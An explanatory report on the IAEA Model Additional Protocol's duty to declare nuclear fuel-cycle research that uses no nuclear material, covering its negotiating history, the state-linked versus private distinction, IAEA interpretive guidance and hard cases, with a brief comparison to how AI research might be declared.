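# Declaring nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and whether AI research could be declared the same way

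## What does Article 2.a.(i) require, and why?

Article 2.a.(i) is a clause in the Model Additional Protocol, a template treaty adopted in 1997 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep their nuclear programmes peaceful. A state that accepts the clause must tell the IAEA about certain research into nuclear technology, even if the research uses no uranium or plutonium. This duty is unusual because inspectors mostly deal with things they can count, weigh or seal. It is a possible model for artificial intelligence (AI), where research can also advance a worrying capability a long way while leaving little to inspect.

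### How safeguards worked before 1991

Safeguards are the measures by which the IAEA checks that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Most are based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Countries that join it without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that follows a model text from 1971. "Nuclear material" means uranium, thorium and plutonium in the forms that safeguards cover, which do not include ore.

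The negotiators of the 1971 model built it around nuclear material because they saw obtaining that material as the main hurdle to making a bomb, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. States reported their stocks and declared their facilities, and on routine visits inspectors went only to agreed "strategic points" inside those facilities. The work is still of this kind. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

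This worked for the material that states declared. Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of such material under any NPT safeguards agreement. But safeguards specialists distinguish a correct declaration, where inspectors can account for everything the state listed, from a complete one, where the state has left nothing out. The IAEA was good at testing correctness but paid almost no attention to completeness.

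### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations Security Council resolution gave IAEA inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than they had ever had, which they used to uncover a large secret weapons programme in a country they had been inspecting for years. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory at the Al Tuwaitha research centre. In other buildings on the site, its scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into new chemical forms and run equipment for enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Before the war, inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings.

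Much of this violated Iraq's safeguards agreement because it involved nuclear material that Iraq had hidden. But a good part of the programme used no nuclear material, so Iraq had no duty to declare it. Iraqi engineers machined magnet poles and ion sources for electromagnetic separators. They made barriers for gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, until Iraq dropped it in 1987. They also built rotors for gas centrifuges and the equipment to balance and test them. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this work was so specialised that the IAEA would have had good reason to suspect undeclared nuclear activity if it had known about it.

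A state could lawfully keep even a whole factory undeclared for a long time. Until 1992, the standard safeguards terms let a state wait to give the IAEA a new facility's design until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. Iraq's centrifuge plant at Al Furat was well into construction when the Gulf War began, and Iraq did not yet have to tell the IAEA about it.

In North Korea, by contrast, the old system did catch a discrepancy. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single campaign. Inspectors took swipe samples from the sealed boxes in which its staff had handled the plutonium, and the analysis pointed to several campaigns. The sampling worked because plutonium leaves traces, but it would not reveal a team spinning an empty centrifuge rotor, which leaves no such trace.

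### The 1997 protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of how to strengthen safeguards that was planned to last two years. Some of the measures it produced fitted within existing safeguards agreements. Others needed new legal authority, so in June 1996 the IAEA's staff submitted a draft protocol containing them to the Board of Governors, the agency's governing body. A committee of member states negotiated the draft from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the result on 15 May 1997.

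An Additional Protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement by widening what the state must declare and where inspectors may go. Research is the first item on the list of declarations, which also covers uranium mines, the buildings on nuclear sites, the manufacture of certain equipment, exports, and ten-year plans for the fuel cycle. The fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that takes uranium from the mine through the reactor to waste.

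Article 2.a.(i) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to declare "nuclear fuel cycle-related research and development activities not involving nuclear material". The state must give the IAEA "a general description of" the work and specify its location. The clause covers research "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state (state-linked research). It applies to work "carried out anywhere", so a state must declare a project it funds in a foreign laboratory. Article 2.b.(i) covers purely private research, which the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only for the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle.

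The definition of fuel-cycle research is in Article 18.a. Research counts if it is "specifically related to any process or system development aspect of" one of seven areas:

- conversion of nuclear material, which means changing its chemical form, for example into the gas that centrifuges take;
- enrichment;
- fabrication of nuclear fuel;
- reactors;
- critical facilities, which sustain a chain reaction at very low power for experiments;
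- reprocessing, which means separating plutonium and uranium from used fuel;
- processing of intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233, unless the work only repackages the waste, or conditions it for storage or disposal without separating the elements.

Under the same article, a state need not declare "theoretical or basic scientific research", or research on industrial uses of radioisotopes, on medical, hydrological and agricultural applications, on health and environmental effects, or on improved maintenance. How broadly to read "specifically related" and where basic research stops are harder questions, and the IAEA later had to give advice on both.

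Bomb design isn't among the seven areas. A state that funded work on the explosive lenses of a warhead, using no nuclear material, would not have to declare it under this clause. All seven areas concern making, using or recovering nuclear material. This follows the older logic of safeguards, which treats obtaining nuclear material as the obstacle to building a bomb. The clause extends that logic to research that could help a state overcome the obstacle.

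The declarations are short. In its *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which are not legally binding, the IAEA asks for a project's title and number, the state's connection to it, a brief description, the objectives and progress so far, the intended use if that isn't clear, and any foreign partners. One of the sample entries, for an imaginary country called Ruritania, describes a project to develop an oven for sintering fuel pellets, which means baking pressed powder until it becomes solid. The entry gives the university laboratory's address, the source of funding (the government), the aim of designing an oven and building a prototype, and the date by which the design phase should finish. It contains no drawings, operating temperatures or test results.

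### Why research without material matters

The IAEA's reason for the requirement is that engineers can develop some nuclear processes and equipment "to an advanced level without the introduction of nuclear material". Its examples are centrifuges, pulsed columns and centrifugal contactors.

A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum with uranium gas inside. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. The IAEA describes the cylinders as 75 to 400 millimetres across, with walls that move at around 300 metres a second or more. At 300 metres a second, the wall of a cylinder with a radius of 0.1 metres accelerates at *v*²/*r* = 300² ÷ 0.1 = 900,000 metres per second squared, or about 90,000 times the acceleration due to gravity. The rotor has to withstand this for a very long time while staying almost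 perfectly balanced. Engineers can work through most of these materials and mechanical problems with an empty machine. Rosenthal and colleagues note that a state building centrifuges would normally do a great deal of rotor fabrication and mechanical testing before it brought in any uranium.

Plants use pulsed columns and centrifugal contactors to extract plutonium from used nuclear fuel. They usually dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and bring the solution into contact with an organic solvent, which picks up the uranium and plutonium and leaves the intensely radioactive waste products behind. Extraction depends on mixing the two liquids thoroughly and then separating them cleanly. A pulsed column does this by pushing the liquids back and forth through a tall vessel, while a centrifugal contactor uses a fast rotor. Developers can study the flow, mixing and separation with harmless stand-in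 chemicals and introduce plutonium only late in development.

A state may therefore have finished most of the difficult work before there is any nuclear material to count. The IAEA wants to know about the research earlier, and it wants declarations it can compare with its other information. Its staff can compare them with the state's imports, exports and purchases, and with the results of environmental sampling.

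A government with a secret weapons programme will not declare it, and Iraq surely wouldn't have, but the clause makes the omission itself a violation. Before 1997, a tip about an Iraqi rotor workshop would have exposed nothing unlawful about the workshop itself. Now, if a country with an Additional Protocol leaves a state-run centrifuge workshop out of its declaration, the IAEA can demand an explanation and ask to visit.

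That only helps if somebody finds the workshop, and Iraq's case is not encouraging. In the year before the war, several governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's centrifuge programme, but none gave the IAEA evidence of where the work was being done. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the governments may not have known the locations either. A research declaration is a weak tool without other sources to check it against.

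### The timetable, and who has signed up

A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. It must then send an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year, or tell the IAEA that nothing has changed. When a project ends, the IAEA asks the state to list it once more, marked as terminated.

Suppose a state's protocol enters into force on 1 October 2025. The first declaration is due by 30 March 2026. The IAEA suggests that such a state describe its research as it stood on 31 December 2025. The first yearly update would then cover 2026 and be due on 15 May 2027. A project that starts in the first days of January 2026 could therefore go unreported for more than sixteen months, unless it already appears in the ten-year plan that the state must also submit. That delay is tolerable for centrifuge development, which takes years, but it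 would be a serious gap in a faster field.

On 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The other 47 include some of the countries where a research declaration would be most informative. Rosenthal and colleagues counted six NPT members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force in March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. By the end of 2024, only Mexico had brought one into force, according to the status list in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally from January 2016, but has not applied it since February 2021.

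The total also includes states with very different obligations. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers all have protocols, but they could choose which measures to accept. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those that concern their dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. This matters for any similar scheme for AI, since the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

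### What the AI comparison needs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model predicts its data well. A **training run** is the process of adjusting these numbers on many chips at once. **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the run takes. It is simple to estimate. For example, a cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and 1.6 × 10²⁶ in ninety days.

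**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower value is better. The tester looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. The average of −ln *p* over the whole text is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

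**Algorithmic efficiency** is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, such as a certain perplexity. If a new method reaches a perplexity of 8 with 10²⁵ FLOP and the old one needed 2 × 10²⁵, efficiency has doubled. The developer can then match the old model with half the compute, or use the full amount to train a better one.

In both centrifuge and AI research, much of the know-how may come before the large physical project, such as an enrichment plant or a huge training run in a data centre. A centrifuge team can get most of the way to a working machine before there is any uranium to count, and an AI team can find a better way of training through experiments far smaller than the run that eventually uses it. If the AI capability is dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, a government that waits for the huge training run learns about it late.

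AI research poses a further problem that centrifuge research doesn't, because better algorithms reduce the amount of compute, which is what inspectors would count. A better centrifuge makes enrichment cheaper, but a bomb still needs as much enriched uranium as before, so counting uranium remains a backstop however good the secret research was. If research halved the compute needed for a given model every year, a training run that would have filled 100,000 chips for three months would need only 12,500 chips for the same time three years later, which may well be below the size inspectors had decided to look for.

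## Why are state-linked and private research treated differently?

The IAEA's Secretariat (its staff) first proposed one rule for all fuel-cycle research, but several governments said they could not promise information they had no legal power to collect. Under the rules finally agreed, a state must declare state-linked research, but it need only make an effort to declare private research, and only in three areas. This difference matters for AI because private companies do most of the leading research.

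Rosenthal and colleagues reconstructed the talks from the records of the IAEA's Board and of the negotiating committee, known as Committee 24. They warn that the records summarise speeches and leave out the private bargaining, which often dealt with the hardest points. The United States Department of Energy paid for their work, but they report the positions of many governments. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the law blog Arms Control Law, praised them for this. On a separate dispute about the IAEA's powers, it found their history more credible than an account that gave little beyond the American view.

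### The Secretariat's drafts

The Secretariat wrote the first three of the protocol's six drafts, and the committee's chairman wrote the rest. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a shorter Brookhaven paper, attributes the speed of the negotiation to the fairly complete text the Secretariat brought to it.

Draft 1, from November 1995, called for the nature and location of all fuel-cycle research that used no nuclear material, at nuclear facilities or anywhere else, "to the extent known to" the state. This applied regardless of who paid for the work.

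Germany raised problems with that qualifier at the Board's meeting in December 1995, although it seems lenient towards governments. Germany explained that many separate bodies in industry and science planned, paid for and carried out nuclear work, with no central authority in charge. These bodies had to obey general laws, but most of their activities did not require a licence or registration. Germany also wanted to know which information a state had to supply in every case, and which it had to supply only if it happened to know it.

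The German question points to a real weakness, because a government that must report what it knows has a reason not to find out. If its ministries never ask what a company is doing in its laboratory, it has nothing to declare about that work, so governments that track their industry carefully have more to declare.

In Draft 3, of May 1996, the Secretariat dropped the phrase "to the extent known" and separated state work from private work. For conversion, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities and accelerators, a state would report only research that it owned, funded or authorized. For enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of waste containing nuclear material, it would report all research, including private work. These three activities are the most directly linked to making a bomb, because enrichment can produce weapons-grade uranium and the other two can recover plutonium.

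The duty to declare private research was now narrower than in Draft 1 but also stricter. A government would have had to find every private enrichment project in the country, even if it had no means of doing so.

### The objections

At the Board's meeting in June 1996, Canada said it would have difficulty providing the research information. Japan said that states could not usually obtain such information from companies and could not guarantee that what they did obtain was correct. It suggested that a state should make all reasonable endeavours to supply the information within its existing laws.

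Committee 24 first met the following month, with 61 states attending, according to the IAEA. The committee went through Draft 3 article by article, and governments then sent in written amendments. Japan proposed moving private research into a paragraph of its own, where a state would "make every reasonable effort" to report work in the three sensitive areas. The committee eventually adopted similar text. Argentina wanted to drop waste treatment and keep only enrichment and reprocessing. Germany wanted to keep waste research only where it concerned recovering nuclear material.

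Egypt and Slovakia went much further and proposed deleting the requirement to report any research without nuclear material, whether state or private. That would have restored the rules from before the Gulf War, when Iraq could build and test centrifuge rotors without having to tell anybody.

Governments were also arguing about whether a state's own laws could limit what it had to report. In July Germany asked for the whole duty to report to be subject to each state's laws, and Belgium suggested similar wording. The Secretariat replied that this would give a state "carte blanche" to pass laws that neutralised the protocol. When the committee turned to research in October, the Secretariat began with the legal principles that a state entering a treaty undertakes to bring its laws into line with it and cannot use those laws to justify breaking it.

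This is legally correct, but it doesn't fully answer Germany's and Japan's objections. It establishes what a state owes once it has joined a treaty, but a parliament must first decide whether to join one that would oblige the state to monitor every company laboratory in the country. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the choice, in stark terms, as one between a significantly weaker protocol and a substantial expansion of state control over private business. The committee looked for something in between.

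### The chairman moves private research to its own clause

At the October meetings, Germany proposed that states report automatically only on work with government involvement. Private research would go in the part of the protocol on "every reasonable effort", and a state would report on it when the IAEA asked. The United States and most other speakers opposed the proposal.

The chairman made the change anyway. Draft 4, dated 18 October 1996, moved all private research from what became Article 2.a.(i) to Article 2.b.(i). When the committee met again in January 1997, nobody objected. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the committee had accepted an argument from Germany and others that general rules, such as industrial safety regulations, did not give governments enough authority to demand the information. Some of the persuading may have happened in the private talks that the records omit.

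Germany didn't get everything it wanted, because under Article 2.b.(i) a state reports private research every year without being asked, on the same timetable and in the same detail as its own research.

The private clause covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the kinds of waste processing that Article 18.a lists. A state need not report other private research that uses no nuclear material, such as work on reactor design, fuel fabrication or conversion. The clause also applies only to work "anywhere in" the state, so a government need not report what its companies do in laboratories abroad. It must, however, declare research that it funds abroad.

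The dispute over national law mostly subsided once private research had its own clause. In January Algeria again asked for the duty to take account of its legislation. Germany, which had made a similar request six months earlier, replied that in most cases countries would have to adapt their laws to the protocol, "not the other way around".

### Is "every reasonable effort" a loophole?

In January 1997 Mexico opposed the phrase as too imprecise and said that it might well create loopholes. The United Kingdom wanted an understanding that the phrase represented a serious obligation. The chairman kept it, on the understanding that it implied "a very serious effort".

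The committee discussed "every reasonable effort" again when it considered inspectors' access to places without nuclear material. Australia preferred "all possible measures", but the United States, Greece, the Netherlands and Austria accepted "every reasonable effort" because they thought it carried considerable weight among lawyers. The chairman then proposed using the phrase consistently throughout the protocol, so it applies to inspectors' visits even when the research is state-linked. A state must always declare state-linked research, but if it cannot let inspectors into the laboratory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

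Mexico had a point, because the protocol doesn't define how much effort is enough. A government could pass a law that makes companies report enrichment research. It could instead write to every university chemistry department and laser company each year, or just ask its energy ministry whether it has heard of anything. The first two approaches would be easy to defend and the third probably wouldn't, but no text sets the minimum. To show that a government had broken the private clause, the IAEA would need to show that a project existed and that the government could reasonably have found it. For state-linked research, it would need to show only that the project existed and was linked to the state.

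The stricter duty in Draft 3 had a worse problem, though. A government with no power to question its companies could have broken the treaty by not knowing about a project, and some governments might have refused to join on those terms. Governments like these can meet a duty to make "every reasonable effort".

The loophole is also smaller than it looks, because it applies only to research that is really private. If a government sets up a company to build centrifuge rotors and hides its involvement, it must still declare the research in full, because it is funding or controlling the work. The IAEA would have to uncover the connection, which may be hard, but the government could not defend itself by claiming to have made a reasonable effort. How much research can go undeclared under the private clause therefore depends on how broadly one interprets the link to the state.

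### How wide is the link?

Article 2.a.(i) covers research "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. Any one of these links to the state is enough. Draft 3 instead had "owned, funded or authorized". Draft 4 dropped ownership and added control and work on the state's behalf. The final text changed "authorized" to "specifically authorized".

The word "specifically" in "specifically authorized" probably excludes general permissions. Almost any company holds some official approval, such as a business registration or a fire certificate. If those counted as authorization, nearly all private research would be state-linked, and the separate clause for private research would cover very little. A permit for a particular research project probably would count.

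The committee's last exchange on the clause pointed towards a broad reading. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the chairman agreed with the United Kingdom that the clause included all research linked in any way to the state. This is limited evidence, because it is a remark in a summary record, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words comes first and negotiating records are a supplementary aid. "In any way" also fits poorly with the clause's word "specifically", since even a fire certificate is a kind of link to the state.

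The IAEA took a similarly broad view in its 2004 guidelines, reading the phrase as covering any fuel-cycle research with state involvement, whether the state acts for itself or "on behalf of any other entity". Its examples of involvement are ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing. The guidelines include ownership as advice, although the negotiators had left the word out of the treaty.

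In the sample declarations for the imaginary country of Ruritania, either partial state funding or state participation is enough for a project to be declared. Ruritania declares a university team's project to write software that calculates how reactor fuel burns up, because a ministry funds it alongside a group of private utilities. It also declares a comparison of waste-management strategies under way in another imaginary country, Uratopia, because specialists from a Ruritanian government agency are working on it.

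Whether research is state-linked depends on the project, not the institution, so one university can appear in both declarations. The University of Ruritania's engineering school is designing its sintering oven with government money, which makes that project state-linked. The university's chemical engineering department is studying how to separate plutonium and similar elements from radioactive waste. The entry for that project names no government sponsor and appears under the private clause.

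### A private sponsor in a government laboratory

The sample that best tests the link is a project called RAPA Isotope Separation. Laser isotope separation works because different isotopes absorb slightly different wavelengths of light. A finely tuned laser can excite only uranium-235 atoms, or molecules containing them, and a further step separates these from the rest. Researchers at the University of Ruritania had developed a molecular version of the method for stable isotopes, which are not radioactive. The project studies whether it would work for uranium.

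The work has two phases. One is a feasibility study of two commercially available laser systems. The other is an engineering and economic study to estimate the cost of enrichment and design laboratory-scale test equipment. Each phase has its own entry because they take place at different locations.

Private money pays for both, but Ruritania must declare the project under Article 2.a.(i) because the work takes place at the Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory. The government runs the laboratory, so it controls what happens there, and in the IAEA's terms it is involved "on behalf of" another entity. The project seems to meet no other test for state involvement. The sample entries mention no licence, and the agency appears to be working for its sponsor and not for the state. If funding were the only test, the project would fall under the private clause, and Ruritania would only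 have to make a reasonable effort to report it.

This result is sensible because the argument for a softer duty was that governments often cannot find out what private laboratories are doing. That argument does not apply when a government's own staff are doing the research, whoever pays them.

The guidelines also include a very similar example, Central Laser Research, Inc., a company in the same town that is developing new lasers for enriching uranium and working out the best frequencies for them. Its method uses a vapour of uranium atoms instead of molecules, but the purpose is the same, and building new lasers is arguably a more practical step than studying ones already on the market. The guidelines list the company under Article 2.b.(i) because its work has no evident link to the state.

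Ruritania would break no rule by leaving out the company's project if it had made a serious effort to find such work and had never heard of the company. It would violate the rules by leaving out the government laboratory, even if the ministry knew nothing about the work there. If the company accepted a government grant for its lasers, even a partial one, its project would count as state-linked. The IAEA accepts that the boundary between the two clauses is sometimes hard to draw, and recommends that a state in doubt consult it case by case.

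## What does "specifically related" cover?

A state has to declare a project only if it counts as fuel-cycle research, whoever pays for it. Article 18.a defines this as research "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of one of seven listed areas. The protocol doesn't define "specifically" or the line between basic science and development. The IAEA has published advice that settles most ordinary cases, but careful officials could still disagree about some projects.

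### How the definition took shape

In May 1996 the Secretariat sent governments a draft protocol and an outline explaining what they would have to declare. Rosenthal and colleagues reprint both. The draft defined fuel-cycle research as research "specifically related to" any of eight kinds of nuclear work. The definition had no exclusions, so a study of cancer among reactor workers might have counted, since it is in some sense specifically about reactors.

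The Secretariat explained in the outline that it meant research on process development, and that applied research on enrichment or reprocessing should be declared where its nuclear purpose was clear. It excluded basic science and research on medicine, agriculture, health and environmental effects, and better maintenance. By the end of the negotiation, most of these limits were in the treaty itself, and the list of areas was shorter.

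| | Draft of May 1996 | Final text of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| What the research must relate to | The activity itself | A "process or system development aspect" of the activity |
| Reactors | Power or research reactors; critical assemblies | Reactors; critical facilities |
| Accelerators | Those able to make grams of fissile isotopes a year | Not listed |
| Waste | Treatment of any waste containing nuclear material | Processing of intermediate- or high-level waste, but only if it holds plutonium, uranium-233 or high-enriched uranium, and with exceptions |
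| Exclusions | Only in the explanatory outline | In the definition |

The change gave governments more certainty, because a state can rely more safely on an exclusion in a treaty than on one in an accompanying paper. The final text also excludes research on industrial radioisotopes and hydrology, which the outline had not mentioned. But it leaves out the outline's test of a clear nuclear purpose and the two examples of it. The examples were design features for radiation protection or for preventing an accidental chain reaction, and components made from materials that resist uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the corrosive gas used in enrichment centrifuges.

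The negotiators knew that definitions based on purpose cause trouble. When they discussed exports, Belgium wanted states to report only items "especially designed or prepared for nuclear uses". The United States objected that expressions such as "designed for" make the test depend on what the exporting country intends or believes, and it preferred technical parameters.

Annex I of the protocol, which lists the manufacturing that states must report, sometimes defines items by technical parameters. It covers graphite with impurities below five parts per million of boron equivalent and a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. The committee dropped the words "for nuclear reactor use" from a draft of the annex. Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom took this to mean that states would report such graphite whatever its purpose. Germany replied that not being very explicit about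 details sometimes helped consensus.

Research has no measurable property comparable to density or purity that would identify it as fuel-cycle research. Two laboratories could have the same staff, equipment and budget, yet only one might be doing fuel-cycle research, because of how it plans to use the results.

### The guidelines of 2004

The IAEA published its first guidelines for declarations in August 1997, three months after the Board approved the protocol. On research, they mostly repeated the protocol's wording. This gave little help to an official sorting a list of university projects, and the IAEA and the states found with experience that they needed something clearer. From mid-2002 the IAEA collected suggestions article by article. It then asked states to comment on a draft, met their officials in London in October 2003, and published the new guidelines in May 2004.

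The guidelines do not bind states, and the IAEA accepts in them that no guidance could cover every case. They probably still carry weight in practice, because nearly all the states that sent declarations before 2004 had followed the earlier version. A state that departs from them should expect questions.

The IAEA reads "process or system development aspect" broadly. The phrase covers work to improve an existing process, so a country that finished its enrichment plant decades ago must still declare a project to make the machines more efficient. It also covers the parts of a larger project that use no nuclear material. If a team tests centrifuges with uranium gas in one building and spins empty rotors in another, the state reports the uranium tests under its safeguards agreement and the empty-rotor tests under Article 2.a.(i).

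The IAEA also takes "reactors" to include the management and disposal of used fuel. This fits awkwardly with the treaty's treatment of waste, because Article 18.a exempts work that only conditions waste for disposal without separating the elements. For example, one team might be designing a steel canister for burying used fuel while another designs a nearly identical canister for high-level waste that a reprocessing plant has turned into glass. On the IAEA's reading, the state should declare the used-fuel canister, but it has a good argument for leaving out the one for glass.

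### The two-question test

Article 18.a excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" without defining it. The IAEA describes this as work on some fundamental aspect of a process. The results may turn out to be useful, but the researchers aren't pursuing an application and the project doesn't address one. To decide whether a project is basic or declarable, the IAEA suggests asking two questions:

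- **The application question:** "Does the research, if successfully concluded, have direct application?"
- **The nuclear question:** Does that application relate directly, wholly or in part, to developing one of the processes or systems in Article 18.a?

A state should declare the project if the answer to both is yes.

The IAEA illustrates the test with two chemistry projects. In one, researchers measure reaction rates that engineers will use to develop a process for reprocessing used fuel. The answer to the application question is yes, because the rates help determine the design, such as how long the acid and the solvent must stay in contact. The answer to the nuclear question is also yes, because reprocessing is one of the seven areas. The state should therefore declare the project, even if the researchers never work beyond laboratory scale.

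In the other project, similar research supports the recovery of a medical radioisotope from a target that has been in a reactor. This work also has a direct application, but it is medical rather than nuclear, so the state need not declare the work.

The laboratory work in these two projects could be very similar. Both teams might dissolve irradiated material in acid and work out how to separate one element from the rest. A country could therefore gain a good deal of useful skill through medical work that it never has to declare as fuel-cycle research. Ordinary safeguards limit this problem somewhat, because if the medical team irradiates uranium targets, the uranium is nuclear material and the IAEA already has a right to know about it.

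Neither question depends on whether the team has built any equipment, so the IAEA says states should declare feasibility studies and computer simulations if they address the development of something in the seven areas. A study of whether a laser could enrich uranium produces only a report, but the report has a direct application because it helps the sponsor decide whether to continue the work.

Ruritania's sample declarations even include the project that compares strategies for managing nuclear waste, though its specialists have so far only reviewed the literature and planned the work. A few people reading published papers can therefore be a declarable project if their purpose is one the declaration requirement covers.

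The test is difficult to apply because the IAEA's description of basic research depends on motive, while the application question depends on results, and the two can conflict. Suppose a university chemist measures how quickly certain metals pass from acid into a new solvent, purely to understand the mechanism. The work looks basic because the motive is scientific, but if it succeeds, a reprocessing engineer could use the measurements right away.

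The reading based on motive seems closer to the treaty, which exempts basic research even if somebody could use it. But it lets a government judge its own motives. A ministry that wanted to hide a reprocessing study could call it fundamental chemistry, and the laboratory's notebooks might look much the same either way. The reading based on results is harder to abuse, but it would require governments to declare a lot of ordinary academic chemistry.

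The IAEA's test is also worded more broadly than the treaty. Article 18.a requires research to be "specifically" related to the fuel cycle, while the IAEA's nuclear question is satisfied if the application is "wholly or in part" directly related to it. A project with five commercial uses and one nuclear use passes the IAEA's test. But only the treaty binds governments, so a government could reasonably argue that such a project isn't "specifically" related to the fuel cycle.

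### Safety research and its neighbours

The treaty excludes research on health effects, environmental effects and improved maintenance. It doesn't mention safety, which overlaps with all three. The IAEA concludes that states should declare safety research, because developing a nuclear process requires working out how to run it safely.

Its examples of declarable work are equipment and procedures that prevent accidental chain reactions, systems that remove heat from a reactor after it loses its coolant, and instruments for controlling reactors. Its examples of exempt work are studies of the long-term health effects of low doses of radiation, research on how radioactive substances move through the environment, and development of a device that checks the condition of a power reactor's main coolant pipes without damaging them.

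The distinction depends on what the researchers are studying, not on the possible consequences of an accident. A failed cooling system could injure people and contaminate land, but the IAEA treats these effects as incidental to the reporting duty. This makes sense for safeguards. Anybody who builds a secret reprocessing plant has to know how to store plutonium solution without starting a chain reaction, so research on that subject is worth declaring. They don't need to know how a small dose of radiation affects workers over thirty years.

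The line between safety and maintenance is less clear. Suppose an engineer develops an ultrasonic sensor that finds cracks in coolant pipes during a reactor's yearly shutdown. This is very close to the IAEA's exempt example. The engineer then permanently attaches the sensor to a pipe and connects it to a system that shuts the reactor down when a crack starts to grow. Now it looks like an instrument for controlling a reactor, which the IAEA wants declared. Most of the research went into the sensor, which hasn't changed. One official might treat the whole project as maintenance, while another might declare it from the day the engineer first mentioned automatic shutdown. The IAEA accepts that states will sometimes have to use their own judgment about safety projects.

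### Four difficult projects

**An alloy that resists UF6.** The Secretariat's 1996 outline gave components made from UF6-resistant materials as an example of a clear nuclear purpose. A new alloy is a less clear case because it is a material that might go into many components, and suppliers to chip factories also want metals that survive corrosive gases containing fluorine.

If a state-funded laboratory develops the alloy for chip factories and never considers uranium, the answer to the nuclear question is no. If a centrifuge manufacturer is one of the sponsors, the answer is yes, because a partial nuclear application is enough. The case is less clear if the laboratory develops the alloy for chip factories but notes in its grant application that the metal should also withstand UF6. Somebody who follows the IAEA's "in part" would declare the project, while somebody who relies on the treaty's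 "specifically" could leave it out, arguing that the researchers were only pointing to a possible market.

A **general fluid-dynamics code** calculates how liquids and gases flow around aircraft, through pumps and inside engines. The IAEA asks states to declare simulations that address the development of a fuel-cycle process, which a general code doesn't do, so a state need not declare it. If a centrifuge team uses the code to model uranium gas in a rotor, the state should declare the team's project but still need not declare the code itself.

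A specialised module is hard to classify. Suppose a university adds a tool for modelling thin gases in cylinders that spin very fast, and tests it on a harmless heavy gas. The tool could help people design vacuum pumps or centrifuges. The closer its test cases come to the speeds and dimensions of a real centrifuge, the weaker the vacuum-pump explanation becomes. The treaty sets no speed at which the work becomes "specifically related", so an official would have to judge from the choice of test cases and from who asked for the tool.

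**A reactor burn-up code** seems an easy case, because Ruritania declares one in the IAEA's own sample. The code, from its university, also tracks the substances that build up in the fuel. The aim is to get more energy from the fuel without reducing safety margins, which is plainly reactor development.

In the sample's update for the following year, the project team has found that it lacks good data on how certain isotopes of the minor actinides, a group of heavy elements that includes americium, react with neutrons. The sponsors approve a separate study, which includes finding out whether suitable samples of these isotopes would be available if new measurements were needed. Ruritania reports this in its entry for the code.

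If the burn-up team commissions a measurement of how a nucleus reacts with neutrons, the work resembles the IAEA's example of reaction rates for reprocessing, and the state should declare it. If a physics group takes the same measurement for a general data library, it looks like basic research, but reactor engineers are among the main users of such libraries, as the physicists know. An official would leave the project out of the declaration if the test is what the group wants to find out, but might include it if the test is who will use the data.

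The same code could also support exempt work. Environmental scientists who want to know what a damaged reactor might release first need to know what has built up in the fuel. If they use an existing code for this, their project concerns environmental effects. But if they improve the code and a power company adopts the improvement, part of the project has arguably become reactor research.

Suppose a state-owned company develops a seal that lets a reactor's coolant pump run for four years between repairs instead of two. Article 18.a exempts research on "improved maintenance", and halving the number of repairs improves maintenance. But the IAEA counts research that improves the performance of an existing system as specifically related, and a reactor that stops less often performs better. Both arguments rest on accepted wording, and neither the treaty nor the guidelines explain which takes precedence.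 A government that prefers short declarations will leave the research out as maintenance, while a cautious one will declare it.

In most of these cases, the officials would agree about what the researchers did but disagree about whose purpose counts and how much nuclear purpose is enough. More technical detail would not settle that disagreement. Some governments have written their own guidance to narrow the range of answers, with mixed results.

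### How the definition ages

Article 18.a names activities, such as enrichment and reprocessing, rather than machines, so it can cover new technology without being amended. Research on a new way to enrich uranium, for example, would be declarable immediately.

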